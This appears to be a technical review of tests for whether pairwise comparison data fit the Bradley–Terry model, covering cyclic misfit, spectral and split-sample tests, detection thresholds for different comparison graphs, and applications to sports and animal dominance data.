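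With only one comparison per pair, the test cannot separate cycles from noise, because both appear as deviations from the fitted scores. Singh and Davidov avoid this problem by assuming that the analyst knows which small group of items might be cyclic. They then estimate σ² from the other items. In simulations with six suspect items among 30 to 200, this test had a power of 42 to 55 percent when half of the pairs had been compared, and 31 to 43 percent when a third had. The assumption is strong, and Singh and Davidov acknowledge that the suspect group is usually unknown and that finding it may be as hard as detecting the misfit.

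### Football and basketball

Singh and Davidov apply the test to the 2022–23 season of the English Premier League, in which each of 20 teams plays every other team twice. They measure each match by the difference in expected goals, which reflect the quality of the chances each team created. The test rejects the score model with a p-value below 0.001. The square root of the sum of squares is 10.70 for the score part and 8.59 for the cyclic part. In 100,000 simulated seasons without cycles, the value for the cyclic part averaged 5.65 and never reached 8.59. Of the 1,140 triples of teams, 195 had a p-value below 0.05, compared with an expected 57. In the most significant triple, Aston Villa outplayed Brighton by 1.15 expected goals, Brighton outplayed West Ham by 2.05, and West Ham outplayed Aston Villa by 0.35.

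This evidence is much weaker than it looks because the noise estimate is too small. The paper's formula divides the squared deviations from the pair averages by the number of games, 380. Estimating 190 pair averages uses half of the degrees of freedom, so the divisor should be 190, and the formula gives half the correct variance. With the corrected variance, about 189 triples would fall below 0.05 by chance, and the cyclic figure would average about 8.0 in a league without cycles. Both are close to the observed values, and the p-value of the overall test rises to about 0.17.

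Home advantage creates a bias in the opposite direction. Each pair plays once at each ground, so home advantage cancels out of the pair's average but adds to the variation between its two games, which the test treats as noise. We therefore cannot tell from this season whether the league has cycles. It is also unclear from the data which cycles to add to the model, since Singh and Davidov obtain models with 0 to 18 cyclic triples depending on the selection method.

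Singh and Davidov (2026) test nine seasons of the National Basketball Association (NBA), each with 30 teams. The p-value is below 0.001 in eight of them and 0.045 in 2023–24. To find the teams responsible, they remove teams until no triple of win rates forms a cycle. In 2023–24 this identifies 12 teams. The procedure overstates the number of cyclic teams because it counts an even split as a possible step in a cycle. NBA teams also meet only two to four times a season, so chance alone would produce many cyclic triples.

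Teams that were cyclic in one season were only somewhat more likely than other teams to be cyclic in the next (51 versus 39 percent). If lasting differences in playing style caused the cycles, the same teams should be involved year after year. Singh and Davidov also used each season's cyclic teams as the suspect group for the next season. For six of the eight pairs of seasons, the test rejected at the 5 percent level in at most 32 percent of resampled data sets. They conclude that the misfit is widespread but that the teams involved change.

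Temporary changes in a team's strength, for example after an injury or a trade, could explain this pattern. The model also omits home-court advantage, which slightly worsens the fit when a pair plays an odd number of games.

### Testing from a small sample of items

In computer science, a property of a large table is called "testable" if an algorithm can distinguish tables that have the property from tables that are far from having it by reading a number of entries that does not depend on the table's size. The algorithm must be right with probability at least two thirds, and it may give either answer for tables in between. *The Bradley–Terry condition is L1-testable* proves that satisfying the Bradley–Terry model is testable in this sense. "L1" means that distance is measured as the total absolute change in the probabilities needed to make the model hold.

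The algorithm picks triples of items at random and checks the cycle condition on each. It accepts the model if every triple satisfies the condition and rejects it otherwise, so it always accepts a Bradley–Terry table.

The proof that a distant table usually fails takes three steps:

1. Choose any item r, and keep its probabilities against all the others. Changing one probability in each triple that contains r, namely the one between the other two items, makes all these triples satisfy the cycle condition. The whole table is then Bradley–Terry.
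2. Suppose that reaching a Bradley–Terry table requires an average change of at least δ per pair. The changes in step 1 must then average at least δ, whichever item serves as r. Averaging over all choices of r shows that a random triple needs an average change of at least δ.
3. No probability can change by more than 1, so at least a share δ of all triples must violate the condition.

The chance that s random triples all satisfy the condition is therefore at most (1 − δ)^s. For δ = 0.1, 11 triples are enough to bring this below one third. These triples involve at most 33 items, however many items the table has.

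However, the algorithm requires exact probabilities, and real data consist of wins and losses. Estimated win rates almost never satisfy the cycle condition exactly, so the algorithm would reject nearly every real data set. A usable version would need enough games in each triple to distinguish a violation from noise, and a cutoff that accounts for the number of triples. The result also covers only departures from Bradley–Terry that are large on average over the whole table. A strong cycle among three items in a league of thousands barely changes that average, and a small random sample would almost certainly miss it.

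### Models that allow cycles

After a rejection, an analyst can fit a model that allows cycles. Estimating each pair's log-odds separately would require many comparisons of every pair, so the available models restrict the cyclic part of the log-odds.

Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, assume that a few patterns explain most of the log-odds table. The table is skew-symmetric, meaning that L_ji = −L_ij. Such a table might arise if each item has two attributes, a and b, and the log-odds are

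L_ij = a_i b_j − a_j b_i.

Three items spaced evenly around a circle in the plane of a and b then beat each other as in rock–paper–scissors. This table has rank 2, as does a table of score differences, and adding more patterns raises the rank. Lee and Chen leave the rank free and maximize the likelihood while limiting the nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values, which measure the strength of its patterns. They choose the limit by checking predictions on held-out matches. The optimization is convex, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at a local optimum.

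They compare the model with Bradley–Terry on two large sets of results.

| Data | Players | Pairs that met | Test accuracy, Lee and Chen | Test accuracy, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, a strategy video game | 1,958 | 1.9% | 76.6% | 71.3% |
| Men's professional tennis | 723 | 6.4% | 65.2% | 65.8% |

The new model also gives the test matches a higher likelihood than Bradley–Terry does for StarCraft II, but a lower one for tennis. Lee and Chen suggest that StarCraft players choose among units that counter one another, while professional tennis players cannot compete at that level with an exploitable weakness. But their model ignores dates, and the StarCraft matches span several years. Some of the gain may therefore reflect changes in the players' strength, which fixed Bradley–Terry scores cannot represent.

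Lee and Chen also report that 70 percent of StarCraft triples violate stochastic transitivity in the fitted model. Their definition corresponds to SST, which a triple can violate without forming a cycle. The figure is also hard to interpret as a measure of structure, because independent random log-odds, symmetric around zero, would violate SST in 75 percent of triples. The improvement in predictions is better evidence against Bradley–Terry.

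Okahara and colleagues instead build the Hodge decomposition into a Bayesian model. The log-odds are the sum of a score part, a cyclic part and, optionally, the effects of known attributes of each pair. The prior distribution for the cyclic part pulls most of its components towards zero but lets a few remain large. The model can therefore stay close to Bradley–Terry when the data contain little evidence of cycles.

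They tested the cyclic model on simulated data with ten items, 20 comparisons per pair and substantial cycles. The 95 percent intervals from a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model contained the true log-odds only 36 percent of the time. The cyclic model's intervals contained them 93 percent of the time, but were more than twice as wide. An earlier cyclic model, which Harry Spearing and colleagues published in 2023, reached 67 percent and took over ten minutes to run, while the newer one took little more than a second. These simulations show the effect of ignoring cycles that are known to exist, not how often real data contain them.

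The model also gives the probability that each form of transitivity holds, given the data. In records of 10,693 fights among ten canaries, the cyclic part accounts for 43 percent of the sum of squares, and every draw from the posterior distribution violates WST. Males usually dominate females, but this advantage disappears between mates. Sex and mating together account for 82 percent of the score part and 34 percent of the cyclic part. For 503 interactions among nine guanacos, the probability of WST is 0.63, so the data do not determine whether the animals have a consistent ranking.

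## The spectral test of Bradley–Terry and the number of comparisons it needs

The triangle-sampling algorithm in the previous section needs exact win probabilities. Makur and Singh (2024) give a test that uses wins and losses instead. They also prove how large a violation of the Bradley–Terry model must be before any test can reliably detect it. Their test is "spectral" because it takes the items' scores from an eigenvector of a matrix instead of maximizing a likelihood.

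### From win probabilities to a random walk

A walker moves from item to item. At item i, the walker draws each opponent j with the same probability 1/d, then moves to j with probability p_ji, the chance that j beats i. Otherwise the walker stays put. Makur and Singh choose the constant d large enough that the walker stays put at least half the time. Because each step depends only on the current item, the walk is a Markov chain.

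In the long run, the walker spends a fixed share π_i of its time at each item i. Strong items have larger shares because the walker rarely leaves them. The shares form the chain's stationary distribution, which is an eigenvector of its matrix of step probabilities. *Rank Centrality* (2012) ranks the items by these shares.

Under Bradley–Terry, the shares are the strengths π_i, rescaled to add up to 1. Apart from the factor 1/d, the walker then moves from i to j with frequency

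π_i p_ji = π_i π_j / (π_i + π_j).

This expression stays the same when i and j are swapped, so every move is as frequent as its reverse. A Markov chain with this property is called reversible.

In the running example with p_AC at 0.889, the shares of A, B and C are 0.727, 0.182 and 0.091. Moves from A to B have frequency 0.727 × 0.20 = 0.145, and moves from B to A have the same frequency, 0.182 × 0.80 = 0.145. When p_AC is 0.40, the shares are 0.420, 0.261 and 0.318. Moves from B to A then have frequency 0.209 and moves from A to B only 0.084, a difference of 0.125. Moves from A to C and from C to B also exceed the reverse moves by 0.125. The walker therefore tends to circulate from A to C to B and back to A, each time moving to an item that usually beats the current one.

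Reversibility alone does not imply Bradley–Terry if the order of presentation matters. Let p_ij be the chance that i wins at home against j, and p_ji the chance that j wins at home against i. Home advantage can make the two add up to more than 1. But if the chain is reversible and p_ij + p_ji = 1, then

π_i (1 − p_ij) = π_j p_ij,

and solving for p_ij gives π_i / (π_i + π_j), the Bradley–Terry formula. The two conditions together are therefore equivalent to Bradley–Terry. *The Bradley–Terry condition is L1-testable* credits the link with reversibility to Rajkumar and Agarwal. It also points out that the cycle condition on triangles is essentially Kolmogorov's criterion, a much older test for reversibility.

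### One equation for both conditions

Bradley–Terry holds exactly when (π_i + π_j) p_ij = π_i for every ordered pair that met. With Π as the diagonal matrix of the shares and 1 as a column of ones, Makur and Singh write this as

ΠP + PΠ = 1π^T

on the observed pairs. Their p_ij is the chance that j beats i. With p_ij as the chance that i beats j, as elsewhere here, the right-hand side becomes π1^T.

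The violation for a single ordered pair is

e_ij = (π_i + π_j) p_ij − π_i = (π_j p_ij − π_i p_ji) + π_i (p_ij + p_ji − 1).

The first bracket is the excess of moves from j to i over moves from i to j, and the second is the position effect. Makur and Singh prove that the sum of the squared violations, each divided by π_i, equals a sum of squares from the first bracket plus a sum of squares from the second. A position effect can therefore make the test reject Bradley–Terry even when the results contain no cycles.

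They also prove that the square root of the sum of all e_ij², divided by n times the largest share, is within constant factors of the separation, so the violations measure the distance to the model. In the example with p_AC at 0.40, each of the six violations has size 0.125, so this measure is 0.24, compared with a separation of about 0.15.

### Estimating the squared violation

The test estimates the sum of the squared violations. Suppose i won Z_ij of k_ij games of the form "i against j". The computation has four steps:

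1. Replace each probability in the Markov chain by the observed win rate, and compute the stationary distribution π̂.
2. For every ordered pair with at least two games, compute (π̂_i + π̂_j)² Z_ij(Z_ij − 1) / (k_ij(k_ij − 1)) − 2π̂_i(π̂_i + π̂_j) Z_ij/k_ij + π̂_i².
3. Add these terms to obtain the statistic T.
4. Reject Bradley–Terry if T exceeds a cutoff.

The expression in step 2 comes from expanding e_ij², which contains p_ij², p_ij and a constant. The win rate Z/k is an unbiased estimate of p, meaning that it is correct on average, but its square overestimates p² by p(1 − p)/k on average. This is because squaring multiplies each game's result by itself as well as by the results of the other games. The fraction Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)) leaves out the products of a result with itself. Among k games there are k(k − 1) ordered pairs of different games, and i won both games in Z(Z − 1) of them.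 Different games are independent, so i wins both with probability p², and the fraction is an unbiased estimate of p².

The correction matters most when there are many items. Among 100 evenly matched items, the uncorrected errors would add up to about 1/k, roughly 50 to 70 times the standard deviation of T. A test without the correction would therefore show large "violations" in data that fit the model perfectly.

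In the 60/40 cycle among three items, all three shares are 1/3 after 100 games per pair. The sum of the squared observed violations, with each pair counted in both orders, is 0.027, and the correction reduces this to T = 0.020. After 10 games per pair, with 6–4 splits, T is −0.044. Over 10 games, chance alone would typically move a win rate 0.16 away from one half, so a gap of 0.10 is not evidence of a violation.

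With one game per pair, the statistic is undefined because k − 1 is zero. No other statistic could test the model in general from one game per pair. A table in which every probability is one half satisfies Bradley–Terry, while a table in which a coin flip has set each probability to either 0.25 or 0.75 is usually far from satisfying it. If each pair meets once, both tables produce results that look like independent flips of a fair coin.

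*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for testing whether two data sets come from the same win-probability matrix. If each data set has at most one comparison per pair, any test's worst-case error rates sum to at least one half for every separation up to one half. The paper's test uses the same correction and also requires at least two comparisons per pair. These results concern arbitrary departures, and a test against one specific departure, such as a position effect, can still work with one comparison per pair.

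### The critical threshold

When every pair meets k times, Makur and Singh prove that the critical threshold for n items lies between two constant multiples of

1/√(nk).

Below the lower multiple no test is reliable, and above the upper one the test based on T is.

The upper bound comes from comparing the violation's contribution to T with the random error in T. If the shares are all of order 1/n, a separation of ε contributes about ε². Each of the roughly n² ordered pairs adds a random error of order 1/(n²k). Because independent errors partly cancel, their sum is only about n times as large as a single error, or of order 1/(nk). T can therefore detect the violation once ε² is a large enough multiple of 1/(nk). The harder part of the proof shows that errors in the estimated shares π̂ do not change this rate, even when the data violate Bradley–Terry.

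The proof of the lower bound constructs violations that are hard to find. It starts with n evenly matched items, divides them into two halves, and randomly matches each item in the first half with one in the second. It then changes the win probability for each matched pair to ½ + η or ½ − η, so every item has one uneven contest and n − 2 even ones. The separation is about η/√n, and the analyst does not know which pairs are uneven. Makur and Singh show that no test is reliable when η²k is below a certain constant, which corresponds to separations below a constant multiple of 1/√(nk).

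A guarantee that the error rates add up to at most one half is weak, but more data quickly improves it. Rastogi and colleagues note that if an analyst runs their test on several independent batches and takes the majority answer, the error probability falls exponentially with the number of batches. Makur and Singh also bound the type I error directly. When every pair is compared, raising the cutoff by s/(nk) lowers the main term of their bound at least as fast as exp(−cs²), for moderate s and some constant c, but leaves a remainder of order 1/n³.

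Earlier lower bounds suggest the same rate. In *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (2020), Seshadri and Ugander study choices from sets of any size. Their null hypothesis is that adding an option never changes the relative odds of the existing ones, which for pairs reduces to Bradley–Terry. They prove that the number of choices a test needs grows at least in proportion to the square root of the combined size of all the choice sets. For all pairs of n items, the combined size is n(n − 1), so the number of choices must grow at least in proportion to n. They measure distance from the null hypothesis differently and do not construct a test.

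Makur and Singh obtain the same rate for other link functions in their work on generalized Thurstone models. The rate does not show that T is more powerful than a chi-square statistic. Makur and Singh chose T partly because a sharp minimax analysis of chi-square statistics is difficult.

### How many comparisons this means

Solving for k, a test needs on the order of

k ≈ 1/(nε²)

comparisons per pair to detect a separation of ε, and at least two. The table sets the unknown constant to 1, so it shows only how the requirement scales and should not be used to plan a study.

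| Separation ε | k for n = 20 | Total for n = 20 | k for n = 200 | Total for n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 | 950 | 2 (the minimum) | 39,800 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 3,800 | 2 | 39,800 |
| 0.02 | 125 | 23,750 | 13 | 258,700 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 95,000 | 50 | 995,000 |

For a fixed separation, the test needs a tenth as many comparisons per pair when there are ten times as many items, down to a minimum of two per pair. The number of pairs grows about a hundredfold, so above that minimum the total number of comparisons grows about tenfold.

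The spectral test can work with so few comparisons because it estimates one number, the total squared violation, and the errors for individual pairs largely cancel. Rastogi and colleagues give a rate of log(n)/ε² comparisons per pair for a method that first estimates the probabilities. For 200 items and a separation of 0.05, that is about 2,100 comparisons per pair, compared with 2 for the spectral test, again with the constant set to 1.

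As with the chi-square test, adding items does not help when only a few of them violate the model. For a 60/40 cycle among three items, with all other contests even, the separation is about 0.245/n, so the formula gives k ≈ 17n, or about 330 comparisons per pair for 20 items and 3,300 for 200. For ten items it gives about 170, not far from the 220 that the chi-square test needed for 80 percent power. This makes a constant near 1 plausible when most contests are close to even, but the proofs do not guarantee it.

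### Conditions on the probabilities and the schedule

Makur and Singh's guarantees require win probabilities to stay between δ/(1 + δ) and 1/(1 + δ) for some constant δ, which keeps them away from 0 and 1. With δ = 1/9, for example, the limits are 0.1 and 0.9. The walker's largest share must also be at most a constant multiple of the smallest. When every pair meets, this follows from the limits on the probabilities, which keep the ratio of the two shares to at most 1/δ², or 81 in the example. The error bounds depend on these constants and become much looser as contests become more one-sided.

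If some pairs are never compared, the comparison graph must be well connected and nearly regular. It is well connected if every group of items has many comparisons with the items outside it. It is nearly regular if the largest number of opponents any item has is at most a constant multiple of the smallest.

The general theorem also requires the best-connected item to have at least (log n)⁴ opponents. With natural logarithms, this exceeds n for every n from 5 to about 5,500, so a typical league cannot meet the condition. For complete schedules, the proof uses a simpler argument that doesn't need this condition. For other graphs with at least log n opponents, the squared threshold is larger by a factor of √(log n).

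Comparing every pair quickly becomes impractical as n grows. Fang and colleagues note that recent theory therefore usually assumes a sparse but connected graph. Makur and Singh show that their conditions hold with high probability when each pair enters the schedule independently with probability at least a constant times log(n)/n. The schedule then needs on the order of kn log n comparisons instead of kn². For 200 items, n log n is about 1,060, while n² is 40,000.

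This number is of the same order as one known to be sufficient for estimating the scores when the model is true. A more recent estimation result, by Han, Luo and Xu (2026) in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, allows the probability of including a pair to differ between pairs, but requires the smallest probability to exceed the level needed for a connected graph by a logarithmic factor.

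This saving reduces the test's power. Makur and Singh divide the total violation by n even when most pairs are missing, so the same separation corresponds to larger errors on the observed pairs. If each item has about D opponents, the typical error per observed pair must be of order 1/√(Dk) for the test to detect it, compared with 1/√(nk) in a complete schedule.

### Choosing the cutoff

The theory shows that the cutoff is of order 1/(nk), but doesn't give a usable number. Makur and Singh warn that the constants from their proofs may be far too large for small data sets, such as those with ten items. They propose two ways to set the cutoff from simulated or shuffled data.

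The first, the empirical quantile method, works like the parametric bootstrap, except that the analyst draws the scores at random from a chosen distribution instead of fitting them to the data. The cutoff is the value that 95 percent of the simulated statistics fall below. If the real items differ in strength much more than the simulated ones, the cutoff may be wrong.

The second is a permutation method, which shuffles the real results in two ways. To remove any position effect, the analyst pools the games between i and j and randomly reassigns them to "i against j" and "j against i". To remove cycles, the analyst starts at a random item, moves to an opponent that beat it in a randomly chosen game, and repeats this step until returning to the start. The analyst then reverses every result in this loop of defeats. For example, if B beat A, C beat B and A beat C, the new results are that A beat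 B, B beat C and C beat A.

Under Bradley–Terry, a loop and its reverse are equally likely, so reversing loops does not change the distribution of the data. If the model is false, repeated reversals gradually remove the excess of loops in one direction. The analyst does many rounds of reversals, recomputes T after each round, and uses the 95th percentile of these values as the cutoff.

Reversing a loop leaves each item's total number of wins unchanged, so the permutation method is close to the exact test described earlier. However, Makur and Singh leave the method's theoretical properties, including how many reversals are enough, to future work.

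### Simulations

Makur and Singh first simulated the matched-pairs construction from their lower bound, with 12 comparisons per pair, 32 to 128 items and values of η from 0.16 to 0.32. These settings correspond to separations between about 0.014 and 0.057. Whether the sum of the error rates exceeded one half depended on η and barely on the number of items, n, as the theory predicts. The simulated test used the cutoff η²/n, which an analyst could not compute without knowing η. The experiment therefore supports the scaling law but does not measure the power of a test usable on real data.

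In a second experiment, they computed cutoffs for 10 to 100 items and 12, 24 or 36 comparisons per pair, using 200 simulated Bradley–Terry models for each combination. When multiplied by nk, the cutoffs were roughly constant, and the two methods agreed closely. The same was true on a sparse random graph in which each item had about (log n)² opponents.

They then simulated a table in which every item beats every lower-ranked item with probability 0.72, however far apart they are. This violates Bradley–Terry, under which advantages add up, so an item should beat a much lower-ranked item more often than a slightly lower-ranked one. The permutation cutoff was about the same as for true Bradley–Terry data, so the shuffling had removed the violation as intended. The table still satisfies SST, and a step-shaped link function would reproduce it from item scores. So the items have a clear ranking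 even when the spectral test rejects such data.

### Cricket and American football

The cricket data cover one-day internationals from 1999 to 2017. Makur and Singh removed ties and matches on neutral grounds, and kept the eight teams that had played each other most often. They applied the test to the most recent season, then to the last two, and so on. T exceeded the cutoffs for most of these periods. They attribute this partly to home advantage, which the table of win rates clearly shows.

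The cricket result is good evidence against a model that ignores the venue, but it does not show that the teams' strengths form cycles. Because T adds position effects and cycles together, home advantage alone could explain the rejection. An analyst could separate the two by pooling the home and away games of each pair before testing. The periods also overlap, so the repeated rejections are not independent.

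For the National Football League (NFL), Makur and Singh used the 15 teams with the most games against each other between 2001 and 2016. Bradley–Terry fitted much better, especially over short periods, but T exceeded the cutoffs when the data covered many seasons. They attribute this to changes in teams' strengths over time, which a single score per team cannot describe.

That explanation is plausible, but longer periods also contain more games, which gives the test more power, so a constant violation could produce the same pattern. The good fit over short periods is weak evidence for the model because T ignores any ordered pair with fewer than two games. Two teams in the same NFL division meet only twice in a regular season, once at each ground, and most other pairs meet even less often.

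### When Bradley–Terry and Borda rankings disagree

A violation of the model matters more if it changes the ranking. Makur and Singh compare the ranking by the walker's shares with the Borda ranking, which orders the items by their expected number of wins if each plays every other once. The Borda ranking requires no model, and the two rankings are the same when Bradley–Terry holds.

They construct tables in which two items swap positions although the separation is only of order 1/√n. The critical threshold is of the same order when the number of comparisons per pair is fixed. A violation near the limit of what any test can detect may therefore be enough to swap two items.

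In the example with 100 items, item 1 beats each of the 50 items in the second half of the list with probability 0.42. Item 2 loses almost every game against eight of those items. All other contests are even. Over 99 games, item 1 wins 45.50 on average and item 2 wins 45.51, so the Borda count ranks item 2 above item 1. The random walk ranks item 1 higher because it spends about 0.1 percent more time there. The Borda count weighs all losses equally, but the random walk gives more weight to results against strong items, and item 2 almost never beats the eight strongest.

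The example proves that a reversal is possible, but the two items are practically tied. No realistic data set could establish a difference of 0.01 wins in 99 games. Some of item 2's win probabilities also approach zero as n grows, and the test's guarantees do not cover that case.

The disagreement comes from the spectral method of scoring. A maximum likelihood fit would not produce it when every pair meets equally often, because the fit reproduces each item's total wins and so ranks the items by those totals, as the Borda count does, even when the Bradley–Terry model is false. When some pairs meet more often than others, the maximum likelihood and Borda rankings can disagree.

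## Testing other link functions, and designs in which few pairs are compared

The spectral test works only for the logistic link function, because it relies on a random walk that is reversible only under Bradley–Terry. It also needs a well-connected and nearly regular comparison graph. In their work on generalized Thurstone models, Makur and Singh replace the random walk with maximum likelihood. Their test works for any fixed link function F that meets mild conditions, and its guarantee covers every comparison graph, even a disconnected one.

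### Fitting on one half of the data and testing on the other

The test has four steps:

1. Divide the comparisons of each pair into two halves.
2. Fit the scores to the first half by maximum likelihood under F, giving every pair equal weight. Each compared pair then has a fitted probability F̂_ij = F(ŵ_i − ŵ_j).
3. In the second half, suppose i won Z_ij of k_ij games against j. For every ordered pair with at least two such games, compute Z_ij(Z_ij − 1) / (k_ij(k_ij − 1)) − 2F̂_ij Z_ij/k_ij + F̂_ij², and add these terms to obtain T.
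4. Reject the model if T exceeds a cutoff.

The first term in step 3 is the unbiased estimate of p_ij² used in the spectral test, so each summand estimates the squared difference between the true and fitted probabilities.

Splitting the data makes T much easier to analyse. If the same games were used both to fit the model and to compute T, the fit would follow some of their noise, and the fitted probabilities would be correlated with the win rates. With separate halves, the fitted probabilities can be treated as fixed numbers when analysing the second half. The average of T is then exactly the sum of the squared differences between P and the fitted table.

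This sum is positive even when the model is true, because the scores estimated from the first half contain error. The model has n − 1 free scores, and each adds an error of order 1/k to the sum, however many pairs were compared. The cutoff must therefore be of order n/k.

Makur and Singh again set the cutoff by the empirical quantile method, with 400 data sets simulated from randomly drawn scores. The choice of scores made little difference in their simulations, even though closely matched pairs add more noise to T than lopsided ones. Scores in two clusters gave nearly the same cutoffs as evenly spread ones, and the type I error stayed close to 5 percent when all items were equally strong.

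Splitting the data can greatly reduce the test's power when there are few items. In the 60/40 cycle with 100 comparisons per pair, suppose that each pair splits 30–20 in both halves. The first half gives equal scores, so every fitted probability is one half. Each ordered pair contributes 0.355 − 0.600 + 0.250 = 0.005, and T is 0.031. For three evenly matched items, T exceeds about 0.10 by chance in 5 percent of data sets, so the test does not reject. Its power against this cycle is about 30 percent, compared with 93 percent for the chi-square test.

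With many items, the errors in the scores matter less, and the main drawback is the smaller sample. Halving the data makes the smallest detectable violation about √2 times as large.

Makur and Singh also tried the statistic without splitting the data. In simulations with 10 comparisons per pair and deviations of 0.06, the split version performed about as well as the spectral test, and the unsplit version made fewer errors than either. Splitting is therefore useful mainly for the proof, and the theoretical guarantees do not cover the unsplit version. An analyst who sets the cutoff by simulation would probably still do better using all the data for both steps.

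### Thresholds for different comparison graphs

The split test is reliable at separations above a constant multiple of 1/√(nk) for any comparison graph. As with the spectral test, the same separation corresponds to larger deviations per pair when few pairs are compared, so the guarantee is weaker for those schedules.

An appendix to the paper restates the guarantee in terms of the average deviation per compared pair. With m ordered pairs in the schedule, the test detects average deviations above a constant multiple of √(n/(mk)). In a complete schedule, m is about n², so this threshold is about 1/√(nk). In a single cycle, where each item is compared only with its two neighbours, m is 2n, so the threshold is about 1/√k and does not improve as items are added.

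The table gives the published bounds on the critical threshold and the same bounds per compared pair, all without constants. A toroidal grid is a square grid whose opposite edges are joined, so every item has four opponents.

| Comparison graph | Upper bound | Lower bound | Upper bound per compared pair | Lower bound per compared pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1/√(nk) | 1/√(nk) | 1/√(nk) | 1/√(nk) |
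| Regular, with a fixed number of opponents | 1/√(nk) | 1/√(n²k) | 1/√k | 1/√(nk) |
| Single cycle | 1/√(nk) | 1/√(n²k) | 1/√k | 1/√(nk) |
| Toroidal grid | 1/√(nk) | 1/√(n^(7/4) k) | 1/√k | 1/√(n^(3/4) k) |

The test achieves the upper bound, and no test can be reliable below the lower bound. The two bounds always scale the same way with k, but they scale the same way with n only for complete graphs. With 100 items and 100 comparisons per pair, both bounds are 0.01 per pair for a complete graph. For a single cycle, the upper bound is 0.1 and the lower bound is 0.01, and the theory does not establish whether any test is reliable between them.

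### How violations hide in loops

The lower bounds come from a construction that Seshadri and Ugander introduced in 2019 for testing the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It starts with a table in which every probability is one half, so the table satisfies Bradley–Terry. It then divides the comparison graph into loops that have no pair in common. For each loop, a coin flip chooses a direction, and each item's chance of beating the next item in that direction rises by η.

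Each item gains η against one neighbour in the loop and loses η against the other, so its expected number of wins does not change. For example, the 36 pairs among nine items divide into 12 triangles. If η is 0.1, each triangle is a 60/40 cycle, and the coin flips can produce 4,096 different tables.

An analyst who knew the directions could add up the results along them and soon notice the excess. Without them, the analyst can only look for triangles whose results lean strongly one way or the other, and chance also produces such triangles. Makur and Singh prove that no test is reliable when

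η⁴ k² × (sum of the squared loop lengths)

is below a certain constant. For a given number of pairs, this sum is smallest when the loops are short, so many short loops hide a larger violation than a few long ones. A complete graph with an odd number of items divides almost entirely into triangles. The sum is then about 1.5n², which leads to the limit of 1/√(nk).

For the toroidal grid, Makur and Singh use the rows and columns as loops, each of length √n. If the side of the grid is even, the cells can be coloured like a chessboard, and the outlines of the black cells are shorter loops that together contain every compared pair exactly once. The sum of the squared lengths is then 8n instead of 2n^(3/2), and the same theorem gives a stronger lower bound of 1/√(n^(3/2) k). For 100 items and 100 comparisons per pair, this raises the limit per compared pair from about 0.018 to 0.032.

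The construction also requires a proof that the altered tables are far from every table that satisfies the model. Seshadri and Ugander use an argument about signs. Scores cannot give every item in a loop an advantage over the next, because they would have to fall at every step and still return to their starting value. Any table that satisfies the model must therefore differ from the altered table by η or more on at least one pair in the loop. This argument counts only one pair per loop, however long the loop is, and Seshadri and Ugander consider the resulting bound for a single loop too loose.

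Makur and Singh instead compute the maximum likelihood scores for the altered table. Because each item's gains and losses cancel, these scores are all equal, so the fitted probabilities are one half and every pair's probability differs from its fitted value by η. They also prove that a table's distance from its maximum likelihood fit is at most a constant times its distance from the nearest table that satisfies the model. For a single cycle, this raises the lower bound from 1/√(n³k) to 1/√(n²k). The argument also covers other link functions, and it no longer requires every item in the graph to have an even number of opponents. The graph only needs to contain a connected subgraph that includes all the items and gives each one an even number of opponents.

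### Choosing which pairs to compare

Fit cannot be tested when the comparison graph is a tree, and Singh and Davidov prove that their statistic for numerical outcomes is then always zero. A test can detect a violation if the compared pairs include a loop of any length with a nonzero sum, so Singh and Davidov are too strict when they state that the loop must be a triangle. For example, if four items are compared only with their neighbours in a ring, and each beats the next by one point on average, no scores can fit the results.

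The rule about trees assumes that the order of the items in a pair has no effect. Makur and Singh treat "i against j" and "j against i" separately, so their test could detect home advantage even on a tree.

Seshadri and Ugander suggest comparing items in a single cycle through all of them when an experimenter can make only a few comparisons. Their lower bound on the total number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of items, n, for complete schedules, but not for a cycle. The contrast is even greater when people choose from larger sets, because a test that covers every subset of the items needs a number of choices that grows exponentially with n.

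A lower bound that imposes no growth does not prove that a good test exists, but Bradley–Terry has a simple one for a cycle if each pair is compared often. A cycle has only one independent loop, so it is enough to test whether the log-odds around it sum to zero. With n items and k comparisons per pair, the estimated sum has a standard error of about 2√(n/k) when the contests are nearly even, which is 2 when n and k are both 100. If each item beats the next with probability 0.514, the true sum is about 5.6, and the test has 80 percent power with 10,000 comparisons in total.

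This deviation of 0.014 is close to the lower bound of 0.01 and far below 0.1, where the split test's guarantee begins. So, at least without position effects, the gap in the table for a single cycle is due to a weakness in the split test or its analysis, not to the difficulty of the problem.

However, the loop sum responds mainly to advantages that point the same way all around the loop. Suppose that three of the 100 items form a 60/40 cycle and all other contests are even. A loop through all the items contains at most two of the three uneven pairs, which together add at most 0.81 to the sum, less than half the sum's standard error. The design saves comparisons by leaving most possible violations untested. A rejection is good evidence against Bradley–Terry, but a non-rejection gives very little evidence about the pairs outside the loop.

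### Testing as results arrive

Many analysts want to stop collecting data as soon as the evidence is clear, but repeating an ordinary test as results accumulate inflates the type I error. If an analyst runs a 5 percent test after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first rejection, the chance of rejecting a true null is about 19 percent. Makur and Singh therefore provide a sequential version of their test. Its error bounds hold for all sample sizes at once, so the analyst can use the data to decide when to stop.

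In each round, every ordered pair in the schedule produces one new result. The analyst fits the scores to the first k₁ rounds and keeps them fixed. After each later round, the analyst recomputes T from all k rounds since the fit.

The proof uses the fact that T for k + 1 rounds equals the average of the k + 1 values obtained by leaving out each round in turn. Earlier values of T are therefore noisier versions of later ones. Such a sequence is a reverse martingale, and standard inequalities limit the chance that it ever exceeds a given level.

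The cutoff after k rounds is

a t n/k₁ + b ℓ √m/k + c √(n t ℓ/(k₁k)), with ℓ = log(3.5 (log₂ k)²/ν),

where a, b and c are constants and m is the number of ordered pairs in the schedule. If the model is true, the probability that T ever exceeds the cutoff is at most ν + e^(−t). Setting ν to 0.025 and t to 3.7 makes this about 5 percent. The factor ℓ then rises only from 4.9 after two rounds to 9.5 after 1,000, so the cost of continuous monitoring grows very slowly. But the proofs do not give usable values for the constants. Makur and Singh estimate b at about 0.45 by simulation, and only for a sample size fixed in advance.

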